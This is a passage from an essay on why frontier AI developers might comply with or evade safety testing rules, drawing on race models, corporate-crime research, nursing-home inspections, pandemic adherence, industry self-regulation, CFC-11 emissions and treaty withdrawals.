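This is compatible with the assurance problem, in which information helps, because the two involve different kinds of information. In the assurance problem, Tarn needs to know whether its rival completed the tests, while the model implies that Tarn should not be told how good the rival's AI is. An agency could publish whether the tests were completed and keep the AI's quality secret, although a long delay in testing might still hint at it. The race also happens only once in this model, so no team can punish another for cutting corners in an earlier round.

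*To regulate or not* (2019) introduced a model of a longer race, which The Anh Han and colleagues extended in later work. A safe developer pays for precautions. An unsafe one saves that money and moves faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its own gains. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, use this model to ask when regulation helps. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, the answer depends on the risk of a setback:

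| Risk of a setback | What developers choose | What is best for them as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Regulation is useful only when the risk is in the middle range. Sanctions on every unsafe developer can help there, but when the risk is low, they can suppress risk-taking that benefits the group. The regulator would therefore need to know the risk in advance, which is difficult with a new technology.

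Han and colleagues therefore propose agreements that developers can choose to join. Two developers may promise each other to be safe, and the other developer or an outside institution punishes only those that sign and then cheat. A developer that refuses to sign can cut corners without punishment, but most developers that were willing to sign then cut corners too. In the model, developers mostly stay out when the risk is low. When the risk is in the lower part of the middle range, they mostly sign, comply and punish cheats. At higher risks, they mostly play safe even without signing. If punishment is too weak, some developers sign only to exploit a partner that keeps its word.

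The conclusion that low risks should not be regulated depends on the model's assumption that an accident hurts only the developer that took the risk. At a 20% risk, two unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones and keep their gains 80% of the time, so on average they gain 1.2 times as much. If an accident also hurt a million other people, few would call a safety requirement over-regulation.

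The agreements also involve only two developers. Tarn can respond to one rival's refusal by skipping its own tests, but if it had two rivals and only one signed, it would have to compete with both using the same model, tested or untested. A single holdout could therefore end testing for everyone or leave the signatories to bear the loss. Han and colleagues say the basic race gives similar results with more players, but they leave agreements among larger groups for future work.

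*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models another version of the race, in which people may discover a developer's unsafe conduct and refuse its product. An unsafe developer that moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe rival takes 60% of the market instead of half. A one-in-six chance of exposure would cancel this advantage, but the chance would have to be higher to also outweigh the money saved on precautions and the prize for finishing first.

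### When a weak rule lowers safety

A rule can also assure a company that others will do its safety work for it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The two share the revenue from the finished product, and each pays for its own safety work. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

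In the simplest version of the model, revenue depends only on the product's safety. In an illustrative case, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, the companies split the revenue equally, and a company pays x² to add x units of safety. In the full model, the companies bargain over the split.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
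|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Developer must reach 1.2, specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

A minimum of 1.8 for the specialist makes the product less safe, even though the companies would have reached 2 without it. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 1.8 whatever happens, so it stops working on safety, and the specialist loses most of its profit. When the regulator sets higher minimums for both companies, each can rely on the other to do its share. The product becomes safer and both earn more than they would without a rule. Laufer and colleagues call this kind of regulation a commitment device because it lets the companies make promises to each other that they otherwise couldn't trust.

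This may explain why a company would sincerely ask for regulation, but not whether it would obey, because the model assumes that strict penalties make both companies meet their minimums. The companies in the model are also business partners who both profit from a safer product, whereas Tarn and its foreign rival compete for the same customers, and each gains when the other falls behind.

### What the models leave out

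Most of these models have very few players. Suppose there are eight frontier developers and one cheats. If the other seven respond by abandoning their tests, most of the harm falls on companies that did nothing wrong, so the cheat may doubt that they would carry out the threat. The models also don't show how many complying rivals are "enough". A holdout with 1% of the market probably matters little to Tarn, while one that is only a month behind Tarn could matter more than the other six developers together.

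The payoffs are also hard to measure. Polyak and Zdyrski based part of their model of drug companies on a prisoner's dilemma in which a company that complies loses out if a rival reaches the market first. Even with 15 years of industry data, they could not estimate this loss separately. Frontier AI has a shorter record and its prizes change faster, so nobody can calculate the minimum value of d for a real developer. The formula is more useful for predicting which changes will put compliance at risk.

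The models also leave out politics. Their companies can only comply, cheat or refuse to sign. Tarn could also cite its foreign rival when it lobbies for a shorter test, or its government might instead press the rival's government to adopt the same test.

A rival's cheating raises Tarn's costs, so strain and penalties could also explain why Tarn stops complying afterwards. A better test would be a case where the agency catches the rival skipping its tests and makes it withdraw the model before the model wins any customers. Tarn's lead and potential fine would then be unchanged. If Tarn still starts to cut corners, it has probably lost confidence that others are complying.

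Companies may also use their rivals as an excuse. A developer that wants to drop an expensive promise can say that its competitors never made one, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it would have kept the promise if they had. Anthropic's 2026 change to its safety policy raises this question. A regulator could ask companies to state in advance which rivals' conduct would release them from a promise and what evidence they would need. It could then check whether a company resumes testing once those rivals start complying again. A conditional cooperator should resume, but a company that only wanted an excuse would probably give a new reason not to.

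## Whether firms can be strained or aggrieved as people are

Penalties and rivals change what a company earns, so they can affect its behaviour even if nobody there feels anything about them. Strain and unfairness are harder to apply to companies, because Agnew's theory depends on anger and Sherman's on shame that an offender won't admit. People in the same company may also react differently. When the testing agency exempted Scree but not Tarn from the two-month test, the news might have angered Tarn's chief executive, amused its engineers and never reached its shareholders. If a company can't have a grievance, the agency could stop holding hearings and spend the money on inspectors instead.

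### Three answers

Many economists would say that only incentives matter. In the simplest version, top managers act in the company's interest, weighing gains against expected penalties as Becker described. Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, describe this as the dominant model in economic and legal analysis of companies. Under this model, Tarn would respond the same way to a fair rule and an unfair one that cost the same, so grievance would make no difference.

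They consider the model too simple for many companies. Managers may put their own interests first, or be more loyal to their profession than to their employer. Middle managers often make the decision to break the law, and their superiors may never hear of it.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents in their own right. They count a group as an agent if it has aims, forms beliefs about its situation and acts on those beliefs to pursue its aims. This definition doesn't require feelings. A group's view also doesn't have to match the view of most of its members, as a vote by three directors of Tarn can illustrate. Suppose Tarn's policy is to stop volunteering information to the agency if the test is a serious burden and the agency is also treating the company unfairly.

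| | Serious burden? | Unfair treatment? | Stop volunteering information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the two reasons and then apply the policy, Tarn stops volunteering information, although two of the three think it shouldn't. The company then acts as if it held both complaints, when only one director holds both.

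On this view, companies have counterparts to strain and grievance that work in a similar way, though nobody need feel them. A company is strained when it keeps missing a target and its procedures trigger a search for other ways to reach it. It is aggrieved when its files describe the agency as unfair and its lawyers have standing instructions to hand over only what the law requires. Those instructions can remain in force long after the directors who prompted them have left.

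Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026) defend a similar way of speaking in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*. They point out that organisational researchers often treat firms as decision-making actors, and that many legal systems hold companies liable as legal persons. But a court can fine a company without deciding whether the company reacts to injustice as a person would.

The theories may also apply only to the people through whom a company acts. Angry chief executives or engineers who feel guilty change what the company does because they have some control over it. Criminologists have applied strain theory both to companies and to the individuals within them. *The Criminology of Regulation* (Simpson and van Rooij, 2026) cites work on how blocked opportunities and market pressure push both towards breaking the law.

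A researcher could tell the answers apart by looking at what Tarn does when the agency treats it unfairly without adding to its costs, and at what it does after the managers who dealt with the agency have left.

| | After unfair treatment | After those managers leave |
|---|---|---|
| Only incentives matter | Tarn complies as before | No change |
| The company is an agent | Tarn complies less | Tarn still complies less, because its policies remain |
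| Only people have grievances | Tarn complies less if the offended people control compliance | Compliance recovers, unless they have passed the grievance on |

To test for strain, the researcher could compare two companies that would each gain $100 million from an early release, when only one has fallen behind its own target. If only incentives matter, both are equally likely to release early. If companies are agents, the one behind target is more likely to release early, whoever runs it. If strain works through people, the result depends on whether missing the target threatens the job or pride of whoever makes the decision.

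### Companies that fall behind

To study strain in companies, researchers need to know what a company is aiming for. Many start from a theory, published by Richard Cyert and James March in 1963, that managers look for ways to improve a company's results when they fall below the level it aspires to. Managers set that level by looking at the company's own past and at similar companies. Later researchers who used the theory mostly studied lawful ways of catching up, but managers can also find unlawful ones.

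Harris and Bromiley (2005), in *Financial Misrepresentation, Executive Compensation, and Firm Performance*, tested this on company accounts. From a government list of 919 cases in which American companies had corrected their published accounts because of irregularities, they paired 435 companies with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies with a return on assets far below their industry's average were much more likely to have misstated their accounts. For the worst performers, the predicted chance of a misstatement within five years was 45%. The figure for companies in general was about 9%, according to INFORMS, which published the final version of the study in its journal *Organization Science*.

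The size of a company's drop below its own past results made no significant difference. Managers seem to care more about doing worse than competitors than about doing worse than last year, which is consistent with Merton's point that failure hurts most when everyone is supposed to reach the same goal.

The result doesn't show who or what was under strain. Harris and Bromiley suggest that managers may come to regard the industry average as the minimum they should achieve, and that chief executives may fear dismissal after several years well below it. That fear is an incentive for one person, and explaining its effect doesn't require a theory of strain.

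The risk of a misstatement also rose steeply once stock options made up more than 76% of the chief executive's pay, and reached 21% over five years in the highest group. Bonuses had no significant effect, perhaps because the average option grant was worth about 16 times as much as the average bonus. Options reward the chief executive personally, so their link to misstatements is hard to explain by the company's own aims alone.

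A correction to the accounts isn't proof of cheating. INFORMS reports that only about one in ten of the cases was linked to fraud or other illegal practices. Failing companies may make more honest mistakes or attract more careful auditors.

Other studies measured lawbreaking differently and also found some effect of strain. *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality*, a study of 80 American industrial companies, found more serious environmental violations in industries with low profits. A company's own profitability mattered only in combination with other factors, and nothing the study measured predicted minor violations. This suggests that pressure on an industry should be measured separately from pressure on a single company. *The effects of corporation- and industry-level strain and opportunity on corporate crime* (Wang and Holtfreter, 2012) also distinguishes the two. If price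 competition made every frontier developer unprofitable at once, a regulator might face several strained companies, with few compliant rivals left to reassure the others.

*When Do Firms Crack Under Pressure?* followed companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, from 2000 to 2017. Companies that performed badly faced a higher risk of serious legal claims. The risk was greater still when lawyers had influence over company decisions, and lower when other companies in the industry had recently been caught. A legal claim doesn't prove wrongdoing, and investors who have lost money have more reason to sue. But the finding about lawyers gives AI regulators reason not to treat a large legal department as a sign that a developer will comply. Under pressure, its lawyers may look for ways to satisfy the wording of a testing rule while hiding what the model can do.

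These companies seem to have become more careful when others were caught, as paper mills complied better after another mill in their state was fined. A rival's violation may therefore tempt Tarn mainly when the rival gets away with it.

### Companies that do better than expected

In a sample of 194 large American manufacturers, Mishina, Dykes and colleagues (2010), in *Why "good" firms do bad things*, found that companies were more likely to act illegally when they performed better than their own aspirations, and also when they performed better than outsiders had expected. The violations included pollution, fraud and anti-competitive conduct. These findings contradict simple strain theory, which predicts that successful companies have little reason to break the law.

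Mishina and colleagues explain this by loss aversion and hubris. Managers who have had an exceptional year dread falling back, and success can make them overconfident. Innovations Report's *When good companies do bad things* adds that they may also take bigger risks because they feel they are gambling with the "house's money". It also says that the prospect of poor results, rather than poor past results, pushes companies to break the law.

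Harris and Bromiley were surprised to find that misstatements also became more likely after a sharp improvement in performance. When a company's return on assets was 40 percentage points higher than the year before, the predicted chance of a misstatement within five years rose above 35%. They suspect that a lucky year sets a standard the company can't meet again honestly. INFORMS doesn't list this result among the main results of the final article, so it deserves less weight than the finding about companies performing far below their industry.

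A defender of strain theory could reply that the fear of losing a lead is also a kind of strain. That may be true, but a defender who predicts misconduct by both losers and winners needs to explain which companies are safe. Part of the answer may be that risk is lowest for companies that improve modestly and rises towards both extremes. Companies just above their previous year's results had a 5.9% chance of a misstatement, compared with 8.8% for those just below. Hubris, however, isn't strain. An overconfident manager breaks the rule because he thinks nothing can go wrong, and a lighter rule wouldn't help him comply.

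Strain theory by itself suggested that an AI regulator should watch the companies close behind the leader, but the regulator should also watch a leader that has just had a breakthrough. If Tarn's latest model doubles its revenue and investors expect the next one to do the same, a two-month wait may seem more threatening to its managers than it did when nobody expected much of them.

### Inspectors in Australian nursing homes

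The best evidence on fairness comes from Australian nursing homes, which are very different from AI companies. After a series of scandals over neglect, the government introduced 31 standards for the homes in 1987, covering areas from health care to privacy. Teams of inspectors visited each home for an average of six and a half hours and rated it on every standard. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai interviewed the directors of 410 homes and compared their answers with the ratings.

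The view that only incentives matter should have fit these homes well, because they had about 40 employees on average and hardly any middle managers, and 76% of directors agreed that they had the final say on most important decisions. The researchers asked how likely the government was to discover violations and to impose each of five penalties, and how severe each penalty would be. The penalties ranged from a $2,000 fine to the loss of all federal funding.

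Directors who expected the government to discover violations complied somewhat better. But neither the likelihood nor the severity of the penalties they expected explained their compliance. Penalties also worked no better on profit-making homes than on non-profit ones, or on directors who owned the home than on those who were only employees.

*The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite 1994), which used data on nursing homes over time, found that the threat of penalties improved compliance among unemotional managers and worsened it among emotional ones. Homes whose managers felt guilt also complied better later. If this is right, the same fine could make one company comply and another resist, depending on who runs it. An earlier analysis by Makkai and Braithwaite had found no such difference, so another study should confirm the result before regulators rely on it. They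 also warn that it would be folly to conclude that business regulation can work without penalties.

*Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (1996) was the first quantitative test of a fairness theory like Tyler's on organisations. It used a second round of inspections at 341 of the homes, mostly 18 to 20 months after the first. The researchers asked directors whether the inspectors were consistent, unbiased and respectful of their rights, whether it was easy to get mistakes corrected, and whether the inspectors took notice of what directors told them.

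As Tyler would expect, directors' satisfaction with the regulator correlated much more strongly with how fair they thought the process was (0.54) than with their home's ratings (at most 0.15). But in an analysis of 192 homes, neither overall fairness nor expected penalties predicted whether compliance improved. A company can be content with its regulator and still comply no better than before, so an AI agency shouldn't treat friendly relations with Tarn as evidence that the tests are working.

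One part of fairness did make a difference. Homes improved more if their directors felt they had some control over the process, for example because inspectors had listened to them. Homes also improved more if their inspectors habitually praised good work. Homes whose inspection team used praise one standard deviation more than average met about one and a half more of the 31 standards. The inspectors reported their general habits, so it is less likely that they were simply praising homes that had already improved.

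The result about control is less certain because directors gave their opinions after the second inspection, so a good rating may have persuaded them that the inspectors had listened. Directors with more influence might also have talked the inspectors into better ratings. Makkai and Braithwaite doubt this, because independent inspectors who rated the same homes gave nearly identical scores.

There was also little unfairness to study. On average, directors agreed with 28.5 of the 31 ratings their home received, and few thought the inspectors were biased. Fairness might matter more in an industry that distrusts its regulator from the start.

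*Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite 1994) adds that compliance improved where there was trust between inspectors and the nursing home. But inspectors behaved more distrustfully towards homes at risk of giving poor care, so poor care may have caused some of the distrust.

Directors also influenced one another. In *Criminological Theories and Regulatory Compliance* (1991), Makkai and Braithwaite found that compliance was affected by belonging to a business subculture that resisted regulation and by a lack of legitimate opportunities, which is close to Merton's idea of strain. Of the four theories they tested, only opportunity theory, which considers both lawful and unlawful ways to succeed, explained a worthwhile share of the differences in compliance on its own. For AI, the subculture finding suggests that a grievance could spread between developers' policy staff at an industry meeting, even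 if the agency had treated only one developer badly.

### Several motives at once

For *Shades of Green* (2003), Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. They describe each mill as holding a "licence to operate", with legal terms set by regulators, economic terms set by investors and customers, and social terms set by neighbours and campaigners. Mills sometimes cut pollution further than the law required because of pressure from local people, but the need to make a profit limited how much they would spend. Managers' attitudes helped explain why mills that faced similar pressures performed differently.

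Fourteen mills are too few for precise estimates, but the study shows why looking for a single motive may be a mistake. The social terms may be weaker for AI, because people who live beside a pulp mill can smell it, but Tarn's neighbours can't tell whether it has skipped a safety test. An AI company's own employees are better placed to notice.

### What a company can do that a person can't

A company can limit its losses. Under limited liability, shareholders lose no more than they invested, and a parent company may be able to protect itself in the same way. Suppose Tarn releases its models through a subsidiary with only $200 million in assets. If the government fines the subsidiary $1.5 billion and can't collect from the parent, it gets at most $200 million. With a 20% chance of a penalty, the expected loss falls from $300 million to $40 million, and an early release worth $100 million becomes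 profitable. Kluin and colleagues cite an Australian study of 33 corporate groups with 1,908 subsidiaries, in which most of the offending took place in wholly owned subsidiaries. They suggest several possible reasons, including weak control by the parent, so the finding doesn't show that companies set up subsidiaries to break the law.

A company that resents a fine can also shift the loss onto other people. Makkai and Braithwaite quote the head of an American nursing home association as saying that an owner who thought a fine unfair would take the money from residents' food or medical supplies, not from profits. If Tarn felt aggrieved, it could pay its fine by cutting its safety team's budget, and the agency's penalty would then have made Tarn's models more dangerous.

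Staff turnover works in the opposite direction, because a grievance may leave with the person who holds it. Of the 341 nursing homes inspected twice, 103 (about 30%) had changed their director between inspections, in less than two years. A new chief executive at Tarn might have no quarrel with the agency, but might also feel no loyalty to a predecessor's promise. Compliance that depends on one manager's conscience may therefore end when that manager leaves.

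Directors must also answer to investors. A driver who feels insulted by a police officer can speed out of spite, but a chief executive has to explain to the board why defying a regulator is worthwhile. This accountability should make open defiance rarer among companies than among people, but it also makes costly compliance harder to justify when no penalty is likely. Company law usually gives directors considerable freedom to decide what serves the business in the long run. Some AI developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider other interests alongside profit. This structure lets directors accept a costly safety rule, but they may still face pressure not to.

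Finally, companies can lobby and relocate, so a researcher who counted only violations would underestimate how much strain they are under.

### Employees who pull the other way

A frontier developer depends on a small number of researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. If Tarn earns an extra $100 million by releasing a model a month early, but researchers resign in protest and delay its next model by two months, it loses $100 million overall. Employees can impose this cost without an inspector or a court, and they often know about a violation before any outsider does.

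Employees can resign, inform the authorities or protest together. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led the team working on controlling future AI systems, and said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to punish employees who raise concerns about risk, and to let them report concerns anonymously. California's 2026 disclosure law now protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

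In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The dispute was about military work, not compliance with a safety rule, but it shows that employees can make a company give up revenue when no law requires it to.

But employees don't always favour caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which existed partly to put the company's mission ahead of its profits, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman returned within days. Some employees probably acted out of loyalty to Altman, while others may have been thinking of a planned sale of their shares. Outsiders can't tell from the signatures who had which motive.

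If Tarn's employees own shares in the company, a long safety test also costs them money. They may then share the management's grievance against the agency, as well as its fear of falling behind. Resignations can also weaken resistance inside the company, much as the Nigerian railways lost their best critics in Hirschman's account. If the five engineers most worried about safety leave Tarn together, they embarrass it briefly but leave nobody inside to object to the next early release.

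A regulator can make it easier for employees to stay and object, for example by giving them a confidential way to contact the testers. It might also ask the safety team and management separately whether the tests are fair. If only management complains and the safety team respects the tests, the regulator has allies inside the company. If the safety team thinks the tests are useless, the regulator has a more serious problem that better relations with management won't solve.

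### Which parts of the theories apply to AI developers

The evidence best supports the view that grievances affect firms through the people in them. Guilt, temperament and a sense of being heard predicted how nursing homes behaved, and a chief executive's stock options predicted misstated accounts. Companies can also preserve a grievance in their policies, as List and Pettit's account allows, but none of these studies followed a grievance after the managers who felt it had left. The view that only incentives matter fits the nursing home evidence poorly, but it fits Shimshack and Ward's study of American paper mills, where violations fell sharply after a fine.

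The part of strain theory that applies best to companies is the link between falling far behind competitors and breaking the rules. It is doubtful that anger helps explain the violations unless a particular manager is angry. The theory also has to account for successful companies that break the law. Merton's retreatism hardly applies, because a company that gives up on both its goals and its rules will probably go bankrupt or be sold.

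The idea from fairness research that being heard matters has some support in organisations, but the broader claim that fair treatment makes them comply has less support. Valerie Braithwaite's postures can describe managers, or the policies managers leave behind. Sherman's claim about unacknowledged shame had little support even among individuals, and none of the company studies described here tested it.

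A director's personal feelings can almost immediately change how a nursing home with 40 employees behaves. At a frontier developer such as Tarn, hiding a model's abilities would require the cooperation of engineers, lawyers and managers, some of whom might refuse. One person's anger should therefore affect a large developer's behaviour less, unless that person controls the company or many employees feel the same way.

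An agency could settle much of the dispute by experimenting with its own procedures. Every developer would face the same two-month test and the same fines. For each new model, the agency would decide by lottery whether the developer also got a hearing where it could challenge the test plan and receive a reasoned reply. After release, testers who didn't know the lottery result would check whether the public model matched the one the developer submitted. The agency would also record who attended the hearing and who decided how to prepare the model for testing.

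If only incentives matter, hearings should make no difference unless they lead to an easier test. If they do make a difference, the researchers could follow managers who change jobs to see whether the grievance is personal or belongs to the firm. When Tarn's head of compliance moves to Scree, a personal grievance should go with her, while one that belongs to Tarn should remain in its policies and keep affecting her successor's decisions.

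There are too few frontier developers for the lottery to give a clear result quickly. Eight companies with four releases each a year would provide 96 cases in three years. Suppose developers submitted a misleading version of the model in 20% of cases without a hearing and 10% of cases with one. Even if every case were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The agency would have to include smaller developers as well, or run the lottery for much longer.

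## Whether costly compliance fades with the years

A lottery over testing procedures would have to run for years, and developers might comply less by the end simply because time had passed. Compliance fades if it falls while the burden, the penalties and the conduct of rivals stay the same. Suppose Tarn gives the agency honest versions of its models for three years and then starts hiding what they can do. If a foreign rival has just halved Tarn's lead, Tarn is reacting to a heavier burden. If nothing else has changed, its compliance may have faded. The rules for frontier AI are too new for anyone to know which is more common, but researchers have tracked people, firms and states under other burdensome rules.

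### People in a pandemic

In 2020 governments told populations to keep apart for months. The World Health Organization worried about "pandemic fatigue", a gradual loss of motivation to follow the rules. Some behavioural scientists objected that governments were assuming this fatigue without evidence. Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of fatigue in 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries between April and November 2020, in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*.

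Their baseline was the first 30 days after a country's first compulsory measure. They allowed for changes in how strict the rules were, so a fall means that people did less under similar rules. The answers were on a five-point scale, and the average changes from the baseline were:

| Behaviour | After 150–180 days | After 210–240 days |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | −0.54 | −0.46 |
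| Wearing a mask | +0.73 | +0.99 |

Compliance with the more demanding rules, such as staying away from friends, fell and then partly recovered, while mask wearing kept rising. Staying away from friends is hard every day and may get harder as the weeks add up, whereas wearing a mask takes little effort and people get used to it. Early mask shortages may explain some of the first increase in mask wearing, but the rise continued after governments had started requiring masks.

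People may exaggerate how careful they are, but phone location data from 124 countries showed the same pattern for distancing. The share of time people spent at home was 6.8 percentage points below the baseline after 150–180 days, and 6.0 points below it three months later.

The recovery is hard to explain by fatigue. If motivation simply declined over time, compliance should have kept falling, as contributions usually do in repeated public-goods games. Petherick and colleagues found that death rates, online searches about the virus and the weather accounted for only part of the fall and rebound, and they don't claim to have found the cause. The baseline may also exaggerate the decline, since people were probably unusually frightened in the first month.

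Later Dutch evidence suggests that the decline doesn't continue indefinitely. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* surveyed 20,475 people in six rounds between December 2020 and March 2022. Support for the measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules, but adherence was mostly stable. The two studies are compatible, because the Dutch one began after most of the decline that Petherick and colleagues saw.

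Fatigue does seem to exist as a state of mind. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* measured it in surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, and those who felt more of it reported following health advice less. In an experiment with 1,584 people, making participants feel less motivated also lowered their intention to follow the advice. The experiment shows that the loss of motivation came before the drop in intention, though intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour.

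The length of a restriction may matter more than how much it covers. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which making a lockdown longer reduced public acceptance, while making it more extensive or less flexible had little effect. This fits the strain explanation, which predicts that people accept a heavy burden more easily if it ends soon.

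For Tarn, filing incident reports is like wearing masks. Once the company has written the software and trained the staff, each report costs little, and after a few years nobody there may remember working without them. The two-month wait before a release is more like distancing, because Tarn gives up revenue again with every model. A regulator could therefore see reporting improve year after year while compliance with the costlier waiting period weakened.

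The comparison is limited because a company can replace a tired compliance officer, but people can't have someone else isolate for them. Petherick and colleagues also found that distancing declined less in countries where people trust each other more. This fits the rivals explanation, though high-trust countries also differ from others in many other ways.

### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and over 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report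 signed by their chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel members, but in the first decade it expelled none for breaking the programme's rules.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members became cleaner faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 American plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted by how dangerous each chemical was, and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members, as were large companies and those with well-known names.

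Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. This stricter comparison is a weak test because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox warn against concluding that the programme made members worse. They are more confident that it didn't make members improve faster than non-members.

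Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same years, so a member could truthfully report progress. After 1990 members kept cutting emissions at about their earlier pace, while non-members began cutting theirs faster, possibly because campaigners turned their attention to companies outside the programme. Membership may also have worked as a "smoke screen" that made careful and careless companies look alike.

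Responsible Care is therefore a poor example of costly compliance fading, because there is little sign that compliance was ever costly. The codes required each company to reduce its waste but let it decide by how much, so a member could follow every code and pollute almost as much as before. King and Lenox also found no rush of dirty companies into the programme or of clean ones out of it, so the membership did not get worse over time.

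They contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that sets standards for American nuclear plants. The institute could pass its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, and did so twice. In one case the regulator then inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. Nuclear operators were also few and faced less competition than chemical companies. Frontier AI developers are few too, but they compete fiercely, so they would probably need an outside regulator even more. They could not easily punish each other instead, because competition law often limits the penalties that companies in an industry may impose on one another.

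The chemical programme was already moving towards outside verification when King and Lenox wrote, and it changed after the criticism. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credits his research with Lenox with helping the programme achieve its promise. He is describing his own influence, so this is weak evidence about pollution, but it suggests that an industry can strengthen a weak promise years later if outsiders can measure the results. King and Lenox had unusually good data, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

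### A banned gas returns

CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used in making insulating foam, destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, ended its legal production worldwide by 2010. Emissions had been falling for decades but rose again after 2012.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, helped trace the source by combining measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how air moves. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers explain that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which more than doubled its emissions and accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. They concluded that somebody was probably still making the gas.

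Caixin Global's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019) reports that the largest changes were in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, but the data weren't precise enough to identify a factory. The Chinese government disputed the evidence and pointed to its efforts to enforce the ban.

Global emissions nevertheless fell sharply between 2018 and 2019, by about as much as they had risen from 2012 to 2017, according to NOAA (2021), the American government's atmospheric agency. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the decline, plus or minus 30 percentage points. Park, Prinn, Rigby and colleagues (2021) report that the region emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with 7,200 tonnes each year before the increase.

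It is unclear whether exposure ended the violation. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals*, by Park and colleagues, says only that public reports and the action that followed in China "perhaps" prevented a longer delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Production seems to have declined during 2017 and 2018, and scientists first published the global increase in emissions in May 2018, so some producers may have stopped before the publicity.

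The recovery was also incomplete. Foam releases its gas slowly, and the region may have held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013. That gas can keep escaping for years after the illegal factories close.

The case fits the penalties explanation fairly well. The ban was no harsher in 2013 than in 2011, but some producers evidently expected to profit from the gas without getting caught. About five years passed before anyone discovered the first increase. An AI developer that exceeded a compute cap undetected for that long could train several generations of models. A training run also releases nothing that a foreign station can sample, so inspectors would have to look for the chips and the electricity, and they would need to identify one data centre, not just a province.

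### When states leave

An international compute cap would bind states, which would then have to control their own developers. Most treaties let members leave, so a state that no longer wants to comply can often withdraw legally.

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Members had left only 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945. The number of exits grew over the decades, but so did the number of states and treaties. As a share of cumulative ratifications, exits stayed about level or declined slightly.

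Older treaties look less secure. Of the 265 treaties from the first five years after the Second World War, 37 (14%) had lost at least one member by 2004. Helfer suggests that treaties may have a "shelf life". But older treaties have also had more time to lose members, and some exits are just foreign ministries clearing out agreements that no longer do anything.

International organisations show a similar pattern. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and finds no recent increase. Countries were more likely to leave if their preferences had moved away from other members' or they were losing power relative to them. Populism and nationalism had no consistent effect, and organisations with tougher enforcement did not lose more members.

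Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain this by treating withdrawal as a bargaining move. By some calculations, governments carry out about 10% of their threats to leave. A declining country expects to have less influence later, so it makes its threat now, while a rising country can wait. In a treaty on compute, the member quickest to threaten withdrawal might therefore be the country whose lead in AI is shrinking.

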